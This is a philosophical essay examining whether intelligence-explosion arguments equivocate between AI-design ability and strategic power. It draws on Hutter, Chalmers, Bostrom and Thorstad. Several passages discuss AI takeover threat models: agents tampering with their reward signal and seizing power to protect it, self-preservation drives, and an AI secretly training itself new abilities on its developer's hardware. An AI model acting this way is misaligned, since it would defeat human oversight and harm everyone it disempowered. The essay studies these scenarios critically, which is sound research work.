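The weights add up to at most 1, and so does the total reward in any environment, so no agent can score more than 1. This means that no agent can score more than 50 times as high as one that scores 0.02, or more than twice as high as one that scores 0.5. If a score of 0.02 grew by 10 per cent a month, it would reach 1 after about 41 months. Growth in this measure might be fast for a while, but it can't stay exponential.

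In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) takes up this problem for his own measure. He begins with a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that is easy to find, so intelligence in that world can't explode however fast the computers become. In a world of chess, the perfect strategy is to search every line of play to the end, but this takes more computation than anyone could carry out, so programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

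AIXI sets the upper limit on intelligence for the real world. Hutter concludes that the numerical advance in intelligence is bounded and that the real advance may be too, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion. He considers a rescaled measure that goes to infinity as a chess program approaches perfection, but he finds the original scale more plausible.

Hutter doesn't think the ceiling settles whether an explosion could happen, because humans may be so far below it that the climb would look like one to us. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for information from the human senses. Hutter doubts that we are close to the ceiling, but he can't rule it out.

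He also suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in the score might determine which agents survive or gain power. He compares this to a race won by a split second, but admits that the analogy is weak. It applies only to winner-take-all contests. Two nearly perfect tic-tac-toe players will draw most of their games, and a slight improvement in one will hardly change the results.

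If Hutter is right about tiny advantages, the danger premise could be true even if scores barely rise. But the score would then be a poor guide to danger, because an increase of 0.001 might make no difference at one point on the scale and let a system control the world at another.

### Speed and intelligence

One popular argument for an explosion is really about speed. Hutter quotes a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

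Hutter accepts that something like this could happen, within physical limits, but he denies that it would have to be an explosion of intelligence. If an agent and its surroundings both run a thousand times faster, the agent behaves exactly as before. People in a simulated society that sped up uniformly would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If only the agent runs faster, it has more time to think between observations and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can get from the same information by thinking longer.

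He therefore predicts that a technological explosion would bring a speed explosion but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He also considers a society of simulated minds with fixed computing power, and finds an intelligence explosion there implausible even if the minds improve their algorithms.

Universal intelligence doesn't measure speed. The environment waits for the agent's move, so two agents that choose the same actions get the same score even if one takes a second over each move and the other takes a century. Legg and Hutter leave speed out deliberately, and treat efficiency as a valuable property separate from intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

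Leaving speed out may be a sensible way to define intelligence, but both premises depend on it. The growth premise is about how quickly better systems appear, in months or years. The danger premise depends on speed because a system that can do a year of planning in a day has an enormous advantage in a conflict with slower opponents, even if they would make the same decisions. A measure that ignores speed would rate the two sides equally and miss one of the main reasons to fear the faster one.

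Resources matter in a similar way. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers take up more and more matter. He thinks the first would be an interesting spectacle for outsiders, but the second would threaten them because they would lose a competition for resources. The threat in this scenario depends on expansion as well as intelligence.

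The framework also separates the agent from the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that AIXI exists outside its environment, affects it only through fixed channels, and would have to be larger than it. A real AI is a program on a physical machine, so it could rewrite itself and people could switch it off, and both possibilities are central to the two premises. The framework can represent an agent that builds a separate successor, but somebody still has to define what makes a successor better. Since nobody can calculate universal intelligence, the agent would in practice be rewarded for improving something else, such as test scores.

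### From a high score to a takeover

Even with these limitations, there is a detailed argument for the danger premise that applies to agents like AIXI. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives. If its operators send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. One hypothesis is that it was the state of the world, and another is that it was the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because a reward arrives in every case that might count as evidence.

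An agent that takes the second hypothesis seriously has a reason to interfere with the process that supplies its rewards. To keep the rewards coming, it also has to stop people from undoing its interference, most surely by taking power from them. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

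The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen lists and defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain terms, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably doesn't start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
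4. It can test this hypothesis against the intended one at little cost.
5. If we can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

A score near the maximum would largely establish the first two. An agent can't do well in nearly every environment without forming good hypotheses and knowing when to look for more information. Cohen gives the example of talking to a depressed patient. It is hard to see how an AI could outperform a human therapist if it were worse at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it.

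The third assumption depends partly on the agent's experience. Cohen accepts that an agent that has seen only chess positions would probably favour the simple idea that winning at chess earns reward. But he expects most advanced agents to have a model of the real world, and so to consider the possibility that the reward comes from a particular memory cell in a particular computer. The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent plans and on what its operators allow. If the agent cares only about the next few minutes, even a short experiment may take up too much of that time.

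The fifth is about whether the world gives the agent a way to seize power, which doesn't follow from the agent's intelligence. An agent that can only print text in a sealed room has fewer ways to seize power than one that controls bank accounts and factories, even if both would earn the same intelligence score. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) include this condition in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, where they say that AIXI would take over the world to secure its reward if there were a policy by which it could.

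The sixth assumption comes closest to the danger premise. In his essay, Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to describe an agent that could take over the world if it wanted to, and he says the assumption is effectively that this idea is coherent. He allows only a 5 per cent chance that the assumption fails for as many as one in a hundred extremely advanced agents, even though he deliberately biased his figures towards optimism. His reason is that he doubts such agents would have trouble outwitting us in a contest over resources and infrastructure.

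It follows trivially from this definition of "advanced" that an advanced agent could take control. A defender of universal intelligence has to show that an agent with a high score would be advanced in this sense. The six assumptions don't show this, and they weren't meant to. Cohen's argument also doesn't rely on rapid growth. He grants that AI might reach human level at least a year before it becomes dangerous, and he thinks human-level AI would pose no existential risk except by helping to create something more advanced. The growth premise would apply to that exception, and the growth would have to be in the ability to take over.

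Some critics question an earlier step, arguing that an agent trained with rewards need not be trying to get reward, just as people don't devote their lives to maximizing the dopamine in their brains. In his essay, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each fifty times. To do well, it has to find out what produces reward in each new game and act on what it finds. He grants that an agent that only plays chess could succeed by trying to win at chess, but maintains that an agent that gathers reward well *in general* has to be trying to get reward.

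This is a good argument about agents near the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, because their score consists entirely of reward in unfamiliar environments. It is less convincing for agents in the middle, which could earn a respectable score from habits that work in most environments. It also doesn't show that an agent that looks for the source of reward within a game would look for it in the computer that runs the game. Cohen thinks an agent that found this strategy effective in one setting would at least consider it in others.

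Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter themselves describe a capable agent with no motive to seize power, which they call BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximize only the reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, so nothing BoMAI does to the outside world can affect that reward. It sometimes hands control to a human mentor to learn, but does so less and less often. They prove that it eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor. Given a further assumption, which they test empirically, they also prove that it eventually learns that influencing the outside world won't increase its reward.

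BoMAI is as impractical as AIXI, since it has to simulate the whole world, but it shows that an agent can perform at a human level without having an incentive to take over. It wouldn't reach the top of the universal intelligence scale, though. Legg and Hutter refuse to limit how far ahead an agent should look, because for any limit there is some task that requires looking further. An agent that ignores everything after the current episode would fail those tasks and score lower. An agent could therefore be safe in this way with a middling score, but not with a near-perfect one.

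Another motive, self-preservation, depends on the range of possible rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examines agents like AIXI in a model where death implicitly has a reward of zero. If rewards run from 0 to 1, as they do in Legg and Hutter's measure, death is the worst possible outcome and the agent avoids it. If rewards run from −1 to 0, death is the best possible outcome and the agent seeks it. The agent is equally good at pursuing reward in both cases, so this ability alone doesn't give it a drive to survive.

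### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a different way to put a number on the ability to achieve goals. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks all possible outcomes by how much a system prefers them and asks what share are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller the share, the greater its optimization power. Taking a logarithm turns the share, *p*, into a number of bits:

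$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the system achieved, its optimization power is 10 bits. Each additional bit halves that share. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a system achieves its second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and its optimization power is 2 bits.

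Measuring in bits avoids the ceiling at 1, since the number of bits can keep rising as long as there are better and rarer outcomes to find. The measure also applies to both premises, since good AI designs are rare among possible programs, and worlds under the control of one AI are rare among possible futures.

But the number depends on how we count the possibilities. A person who wants twenty lights on, and turns on all twenty switches, has achieved the best of 1,048,576 combinations, which is 20 bits. A general who wins a war has achieved the better of two outcomes, which is 1 bit. Nobody would conclude that the person at the light switches is more powerful. If we described the war in more detail, or asked how often a general who gave random orders would win it, the victory might be worth hundreds of bits. The usual explanation of the measure is that a one-in-a-million result (19.9 bits)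 would take a million random tries to match. *How to measure optimisation power* makes the related objection that this leaves unclear what counts as a random try.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with this by assuming a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. That makes the calculation definite, but someone still has to choose the default. Comparing 30 bits of chip design with 10 bits of diplomacy therefore means little unless we have a reason to choose the two defaults in the same way.

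The bits also measure a result, not the skill behind it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a program can now mechanically play provably correct checkers, and thought Yudkowsky's reasoning implied that checkers requires no optimization power. The program can still score highly in bits, but the score doesn't show whether it could do anything else. A system that copies a good AI design gets as many bits as one that invents it, but only the inventor is likely to produce a better design next.

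In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition excludes the checkers program, because it requires hitting narrow targets in many different areas. But to get one number, we have to combine the bits from different areas. If we take a weighted average, systems like A, B and C can appear again. If we take the lowest figure from any area, a high score guarantees both AI-design ability and skill in strategic contests. But then a system becomes more intelligent only when it improves at whatever it does worst, and progress in AI design gives us no reason to expect that.

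The word "efficient" means that the resources a system uses also count. Legg and Hutter leave this out, and it affects the two premises differently. Efficiency matters a great deal for growth, because a system that gets better designs out of the same computers can keep improving without waiting for new factories. In a struggle for control, total effect matters more than efficiency. If one side gets 10 bits from one unit of computing power and the other gets 20 bits from ten units, the first is five times as efficient, but the second may still win.

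## The reply that two linked abilities are enough

Legg and Hutter's score and Yudkowsky's bits are both attempts to cover AI-design ability and strategic power with one number. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the argument can do without such a number. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) first presents the intelligence explosion on the assumption that some measure gives every system an intelligence value. He drops this assumption in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence" and replaces intelligence with two abilities. The first can be used to increase itself, and the second is the one we have reason to care about. If the second rises far enough when the first does, both will reach extreme levels, whichever of them we call "intelligence".

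### Two capacities in place of one

Chalmers calls the abilities *G* and *H*. *G* has to be self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have *G*. *H* can be any capacity that matters to us, such as doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace or being happy. Many of these don't amplify themselves. Being happy, for instance, doesn't enable someone to create even happier people. We can therefore expect such a capacity to explode only if it is linked to one that does amplify itself.

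In the original argument, intelligence served as both *G* and *H*. Chalmers suggests that *G* could instead be programming ability and *H* some specific kind of reasoning. In the argument for AI risk, *G* would be AI-design ability and *H* strategic power. Naming the two abilities separately prevents the meaning of "intelligence" from shifting partway through the argument.

To make the argument exact, Chalmers supposes that we can give every system a positive number for *G* and another for *H*, with higher numbers for greater capacity. He then defines four terms:

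- *G′* ("G prime") measures the capacity to create systems with *G*. A system's *G′* is the highest *G* among all the systems that it could create.
- *G* strictly tracks *H* if a system that exceeds another in *G* always exceeds it in *H* by at least the same ratio. In symbols, if *G(a)* > *G(b)*, then *H(a)/H(b)* ≥ *G(a)/G(b)*.
- *G* loosely tracks *H* if, for any level of *H*, there is a level of *G* above which every system exceeds that level of *H*.
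- *G* is self-amplifying relative to a system if that system can create another with more *G* than itself, and *G* strictly tracks *G′* in everything downstream, meaning every system in a chain of creations with ever higher *G*.

Strict tracking is a demanding condition. If one AI is a 20 per cent better designer than another, the best designer the first can build must be at least 20 per cent better than the best the second can build.

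The argument itself is short:

1. *G* is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. *G* loosely tracks *H* in systems downstream from us.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose *G* and *H* far exceed human levels.

A defeater is anything that keeps systems from using their capacity to create other systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or unwillingness.

### The proof and its numbers

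Suppose people can create an AI that is a 10 per cent better designer than they are. By strict tracking, the best designer that this AI can create is at least 10 per cent better than the best designer that people can create. The AI is itself one of the designers that people can create, so it is no better than the best of them. It can therefore create a successor at least 10 per cent better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the successor, and so on down the line. If δ is the ratio between the first AI's *G* and ours (1.1 in this example), then after *n* generations

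$$G(AI_n) \ge \delta^n\, G(AI_0)$$

where AI₀ is us. Since δ is greater than 1, *G* eventually passes any level, and because *G* loosely tracks *H*, so does *H*.

Chalmers points out that *G* doesn't have to keep amplifying itself forever. If a 100-fold rise in *H* requires a 1,000-fold rise in *G*, then *G* only has to amplify itself until it has risen 1,000-fold. At 10 per cent per generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a 100-fold rise in *G*.

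The proof doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. If each one takes two years, 73 generations take 146 years. The growth premise is that better systems arrive *rapidly*, so it needs a further assumption about time. Chalmers supplies one in his original argument when he suggests that AIs above human level will run on much faster hardware than ours.

Everything also depends on the gains not shrinking. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent increase leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplying these together gives

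$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

The total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Gains that shrink more slowly can add up without limit and still fall far short of an explosion. If the *n*th gain is 10 per cent divided by *n* (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total has no ceiling, but the first doubling takes more than 600 generations.

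The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that Chalmers's original argument is unsound because gains could shrink rapidly. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers that he had defined each step as an improvement of at least some fixed size, so a series of ever smaller steps isn't a counterexample. He is right, and his conclusion does follow from his premises, but the growth claim would still be false if gains shrank as McDermott describes.

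### How closely strategic power must follow

Loose tracking is much weaker than strict tracking because it allows *H* to lag far behind *G*. The table shows two possible links between *G* and *H*, using formulas I chose only to illustrate the definitions.

| AI-design ability, *G* | *H* if *H* = 1 + log₁₀ *G* | *H* if *H* = 10*G*/(*G* + 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 3 | 9.1 |
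| 1,000 | 4 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 9.9999 |

With the logarithmic link, *H* rises by only one point each time *G* rises tenfold. This still counts as loose tracking, since a large enough *G* brings *H* to any level we name. With the other link, *H* rises quickly at first but levels off, and loose tracking fails because no amount of *G* brings *H* to 10. Strategic power might level off like this if, beyond some point, the outcome of a conflict depended mostly on luck or on facts neither side could find out.

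Chalmers writes that *G* will explode "and H will explode with it", but loose tracking does not guarantee that *H* will explode. If *G* grows by 10 per cent per generation, it takes about 24 generations to rise tenfold, so under the logarithmic link *H* gains one point every 24 generations. *H* still rises without limit, but at a steady rate.

For the danger premise, however, the pace of *H* matters less than whether it passes the level needed to take control. Suppose this level is 6. Under the levelling-off link, *H* reaches 6 when *G* reaches 15, which takes 29 generations starting from 1. Under the logarithmic link, *G* has to reach 100,000, which takes 121 generations. A dangerous system therefore appears much sooner under the levelling-off link, even though only the logarithmic link meets Chalmers's condition. If taking control requires an *H* of 12 instead, a dangerous system never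 appears under the levelling-off link.

A defender of the AI risk argument can therefore assume something weaker than loose tracking. The link between the two abilities only has to hold at the level of *H* at which a system could take control. But the defender then needs to know roughly where that level is and how much AI-design ability would bring a system there, and neither can be derived from the algebra.

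### Which systems the link has to cover

Chalmers requires the link between *G* and *H* to hold only in some type of system that we can create and that can go on creating better systems of the same type. Finding a system that was brilliant at designing AI but hopeless at strategy therefore wouldn't refute the argument.

This is a useful reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect AI to have a strange mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Even if AIs trained only on computer code can get better at programming without getting better at strategy, AIs trained on all kinds of human writing might get better at both together. An intelligence explosion among AIs trained on human writing could then still be dangerous.

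The same type of AI has to satisfy both premises, though. If only the code-trained AIs can build ever better designers, and only the broadly educated AIs become good strategists, then no type has a *G* that both amplifies itself and raises *H*. Someone who took the evidence for growth from one type and the evidence for danger from the other would again make the mistake of using one word in two senses, this time "AI".

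Designers also may not stick to the dangerous type, since developers who want the best AI researcher for their money might prefer a specialist with no strategic skill. But strategic skill may be useful in research, for example in dividing work among thousands of agents or deciding which projects to drop. Chalmers allows for this possibility, saying that *G* need not amplify itself alone, as long as high values of *G* and *H* together lead to significantly higher values of each.

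His other weakening goes further, requiring *G* to track only *H′*, the capacity to *create* systems with *H*, and not *H* itself. His example is happiness. Nobody expects a skilled designer to be especially happy, but it is a little more plausible that one could create happy systems. Happiness might then explode along with design ability, either in the main line of successors or in what Chalmers calls offshoots.

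Strategic power fits this pattern better than happiness does. Of the three imaginary systems described earlier, A was excellent at AI design and poor in strategic contests, while B was the reverse. Although A looks harmless by itself, its weakness in contests may be temporary if it can build B or give itself B's skills. AI design involves creating capable systems, so it would be odd if a superb AI designer could create only more AI designers.

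But changing *H* to *H′* weakens the argument. If *G* tracks *H* directly, any system with enough AI-design ability already has strategic power. If *G* tracks only *H′*, such a system could produce strategic power, but somebody still has to choose to do it.

### From AI design to the other superpowers

Bostrom describes this route more concretely. In his view, a system that can learn and so increase its own intelligence has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on cognitive superpowers, gives the example of an AI that uses strong skills in AI research to give itself social skills. It also notes that AIs might have very different skill profiles.

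This reply answers Fodor better than the growth equation does. Fodor objected that a system with one cognitive strength need not have the other superpowers. Bostrom can agree, because the AI could start with only intelligence amplification and use it to acquire the other five. Whether it can do so depends on several conditions.

An AI that can design better AIs will do so only if it or someone else has a motive. Chalmers thinks a lack of motive is the obstacle most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might design AIs that don't want to create successors, or the AIs might realise that creating successors is against their own interests. A single AI that greatly valued creating better AI could overcome this obstacle if it came first, but other AIs might keep it in check if it came later. People could also supply the motive. A company or government might order an AI that is excellent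 at designing AIs to build a system for hacking or military planning, and that AI would need no ambitions of its own.

Resources matter as well. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of a resource such as energy. He expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI, and AIs to find new ways of using them. But plentiful energy is of little use to an AI that controls none of it. An AI that runs on its developer's computers would have to train its new abilities on those computers, either with permission or in secret.

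An AI designer also needs feedback, since it can improve a skill only if it can tell whether the new version is better than the old. This is easy for programming, because the designer can run the program and see whether it works. Hacking is also fairly easy to practise, at least against copies of ordinary software. Persuasion requires either people to practise on or a very accurate model of how people respond. Taking control of the world is the hardest case, because there are no past examples to learn from and a failed attempt may alert everyone. The designer could learn something from history books and war games, but it couldn't check how well those lessons apply to a real struggle.

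These conditions make it likely that a gifted AI designer would acquire some superpowers more easily than others. Meeting the conditions also takes time, which the AI's opponents can use to notice what is happening, to stop it or to strengthen their own systems. How much time they have depends on the growth premise, so that premise supports both the claim that the AI will reach a high level of ability and the claim that it will be well ahead of everyone else.

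The process may also give power to something other than the designer. A designer that adds strategic skill to itself gains the power, but if it builds a separate system, that system has the power and the designer has to trust it to do what the designer wants. People face the same problem when they build AI, and a designer that is bad at strategy and persuasion would be poorly placed to control a system that excels at both. An AI that understood this might decide not to build the system. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention a related argument by Salib that AI systems will not want to improve themselves and will therefore hold back progress.

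It may not matter to humanity whether the designer or its product takes control, but the difference changes the danger premise. The premise would become that an AI with great AI-design ability could bring about a system that could take control, rather than that it could take control itself. The argument would then also need the claim that the AI, or the people who use it, probably will bring about such a system.

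### Whether AI-design ability amplifies itself

A perfect link between *G* and *H* would be harmless if *G* never rose very far. Chalmers calls the claim that *G* will rise far the proportionality thesis. Stated in terms of intelligence, it says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Strict tracking between *G* and *G′* is the same thesis without the word "intelligence". After reading 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none focused on the thesis. He suspected that the success of his arguments "may turn largely" on it and on what the range of possible minds is like.

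A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed why the thesis isn't obvious. A superteacher is a teacher trained to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, producing a "teaching explosion". The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually reduce the gains. A defender of the intelligence explosion can rightly reply that AI designers aren't limited to improving human brains, but this removes only one possible source of shrinking gains.

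Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says the difference in their design capacities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that large gains will continue through a long series of improvements. He accepts that the thesis may have held at some moments in history, and denies only that it will continue to hold.

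His other objection is that Chalmers equivocates between intelligence and design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the Turing example doesn't show the effect of greater intelligence. Chalmers could replace "intelligence" with "design capacity" throughout, as his own method recommends. But then the example would have to show that a small difference in design capacity between two people led to a large difference in the design capacity of the machines they built. It isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

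This is a strong objection to the example. It also shows that replacing "intelligence" with *G* doesn't by itself prevent equivocation, because *G* still has to mean the same thing for the designer and for what it designs.

Thorstad also gives general reasons to expect the gains to shrink. One is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s (adjusted for inflation), but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at a regular rate because the industry used far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it would affect AI researchers as well as human ones.

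Another reason is that the slowest parts of a process limit its speed, as in Fodor's example of instant coding. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and it isn't plausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also faces physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in performance. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

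The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks because it relies on Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. The evidence about research productivity is better, but it doesn't rule out an explosion either. Chip research became eighteen times less productive, yet chips kept improving because research effort grew as well. In an intelligence explosion, the AIs themselves would supply the extra effort. The outcome depends on whether better AIs add effort faster than the problems get harder, and neither Turing's work nor the history of chip research can settle that.

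Bostrom's case for rapid growth relies partly on the same history of chips. He supposes that researchers have been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months with roughly constant effort. If so, recalcitrance must fall as capacity rises, since the same effort produces ever larger gains. Now suppose that an AI starts to help, that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, and that at first it contributes as much as the human researchers do. If *I* is its intelligence as a multiple of the starting value, and *t* is the time in months, then

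$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I\,(1 + I), \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{18}$$

The 1 in the brackets is the effort of the human researchers, the *I* in the brackets is the AI's own effort, and the *I* in front comes from the falling recalcitrance. The solution is

$$I(t) = \frac{e^{kt}}{2 - e^{kt}}$$

Intelligence doubles in about 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting value just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. This is hyperbolic growth, which is much faster than the exponential growth in Chalmers's proof.

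Thorstad rejects both historical assumptions. The effort that went into chips was far from constant, and doubling the number of transistors does not double a system's intelligence. He argues that, with these corrections, the history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising, and Bostrom's equation no longer gives even exponential growth. He also warns against extending any rapid trend indefinitely. A 1960 model treated world population growth as hyperbolic and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

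Thorstad also finds the rest of Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance unpersuasive. Some of it describes plausible improvements, such as better hardware or more training data, but doesn't show that they would be large and sustained enough for an explosion. Other parts, such as the suggestion that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, seem to him to restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

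Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's figures is convincing. But he concludes that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe in an explosion, which doesn't show that one won't happen. He says his reasons don't make an explosion physically impossible, and he puts the burden of proof on its defenders because their claim is so extraordinary.

Chalmers has another reply that doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis. Even if better algorithms soon stopped bringing gains, AIs could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being would be far beyond us even if its algorithms were close to their limits. This matters for the danger premise because strategic power could then rise a long way without an explosion in AI-design ability. The argument would no longer need *G* to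 amplify itself, but it would need another explanation of how the AI became so fast and got so many computers.

### Arguments that don't mention intelligence

Some writers go further than Chalmers and argue for existential risk without assuming an intelligence explosion. Thorstad describes one such argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), who replaces Bostrom's superpowers with more ordinary sources of power, such as hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. The list makes the danger premise clearer because we can consider each item separately. We can ask whether an AI could steal money, for instance, without first asking how intelligent it is.

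Thorstad welcomes such arguments but thinks they need more support than Bostrom's. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have more time to compete with it and people have more time to react, so one AI is less likely to dominate the world. If the AI has no superpowers, somebody has to explain how its ordinary abilities would lead to a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. So it is not enough to show that an AI could cause a financial disaster, manipulate people or misfire weapons. He thinks Carlsmith doesn't argue at length that these powers would let AI permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

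The comparison with nuclear weapons is more relevant to extinction than to control, because a group can seize a government without being able to kill everyone in the country. But Thorstad is right that listing a system's abilities doesn't explain how it would use them together against people who resist.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use an even simpler argument:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
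2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means having the kind of capabilities a system would need to threaten humanity's survival. The phrase has this meaning in both premises, so the argument doesn't equivocate. The paper defines failing to survive as becoming extinct, nearly extinct or unable to make meaningful choices about humanity's future. Under this definition, humanity would still survive if an AI took political control but left people a good deal of personal freedom, although the paper invites readers to substitute other definitions.

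This wording avoids Fodor's objection by defining "extremely powerful" in terms of an AI's effects. In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues consider fairly weak AIs that drive humanity extinct over hundreds of years. These AIs would count as powerful enough because they caused extinction. We might therefore recognise an AI's power in this sense only afterwards. The definition doesn't specify which abilities an AI would need or how we could test for them in advance.

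The first premise therefore has to establish everything that the growth and danger premises used to establish together. Cappelen and colleagues support it in several ways, including by appeal to recursive self-improvement, the process behind the growth premise. But that is an argument for rising *intelligence*, and the premises now refer to *power* instead. If intelligence here means AI-design ability, the reader still needs a reason to think that it will bring the capabilities that threaten humanity.

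Another way to support the premise avoids this problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of roughly human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. They call this "supernumerosity" to distinguish it from superintelligence. These AIs wouldn't need to be brilliant designers or to have gained power by improving themselves, because people would have given it to them. But this support doesn't involve an intelligence explosion, and it depends on how much power people hand over as well as on what AI can do.

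The replies to critics also explain why power has to be relative. Countries with conflicting goals often stay at peace because each fears the damage the other could do. Deterrence works only if their powers are roughly comparable, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. By the same reasoning, an AI's abilities might be enough to take control in a world without other advanced AIs but not in a world with many. Strategic power may therefore be hard to express as a number that depends on the AI alone, as Chalmers's *H* is supposed to.

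None of these arguments has to use "intelligence" in two senses. But to get from an intelligence explosion to a loss of control, each must assume that AIs which become good enough at designing AI will also be able to take control, or will produce systems that can. This seemed to follow from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at strategy. Once AI-design ability and strategic power have separate names, the link between them is a claim about how AI systems develop that needs evidence.

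## What one number can and cannot do for two abilities

Instead of searching for evidence, a defender of the argument might hope to define intelligence so that a high score implies both great AI-design ability and great strategic power. A short proof shows exactly when such a score exists.

### The same-order condition

Let *D* be a system's AI-design ability and *P* its strategic power, and suppose for now that both are numbers. A single score, *I*, can represent both abilities only if *D* and *P* are non-decreasing functions of *I*, meaning that *I* determines both and neither falls as *I* rises.

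Such a score exists if and only if no system is better than another at AI design but worse in strategic power. This same-order condition permits ties, so two systems with equal strategic power may differ in how well they design AI.

If the score exists, the condition must hold. Suppose system X is a better designer than system Y. X must then have the higher score, because with an equal or lower score its *D* could not be higher. Since *P* never falls as the score rises, X is at least as powerful as Y.

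To see that the condition is enough, suppose it holds and add the two abilities together:

$$I = D + P$$

If system X's total is at least as high as system Y's, then X is at least as good a designer as Y. Under the condition, a worse designer than Y could not be more powerful than Y, so its total would be lower than Y's. The same reasoning shows that X is at least as powerful as Y. Two systems with equal totals therefore have the same *D* and the same *P*, so the total determines both abilities, and neither falls as the total rises.

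Mathematicians call quantities that satisfy this condition comonotonic. Wang and Zitikis (2019) express the condition as an inequality, which for *D* and *P* has to hold for every pair of systems:

$$\bigl(D(X)-D(Y)\bigr)\bigl(P(X)-P(Y)\bigr) \ge 0$$

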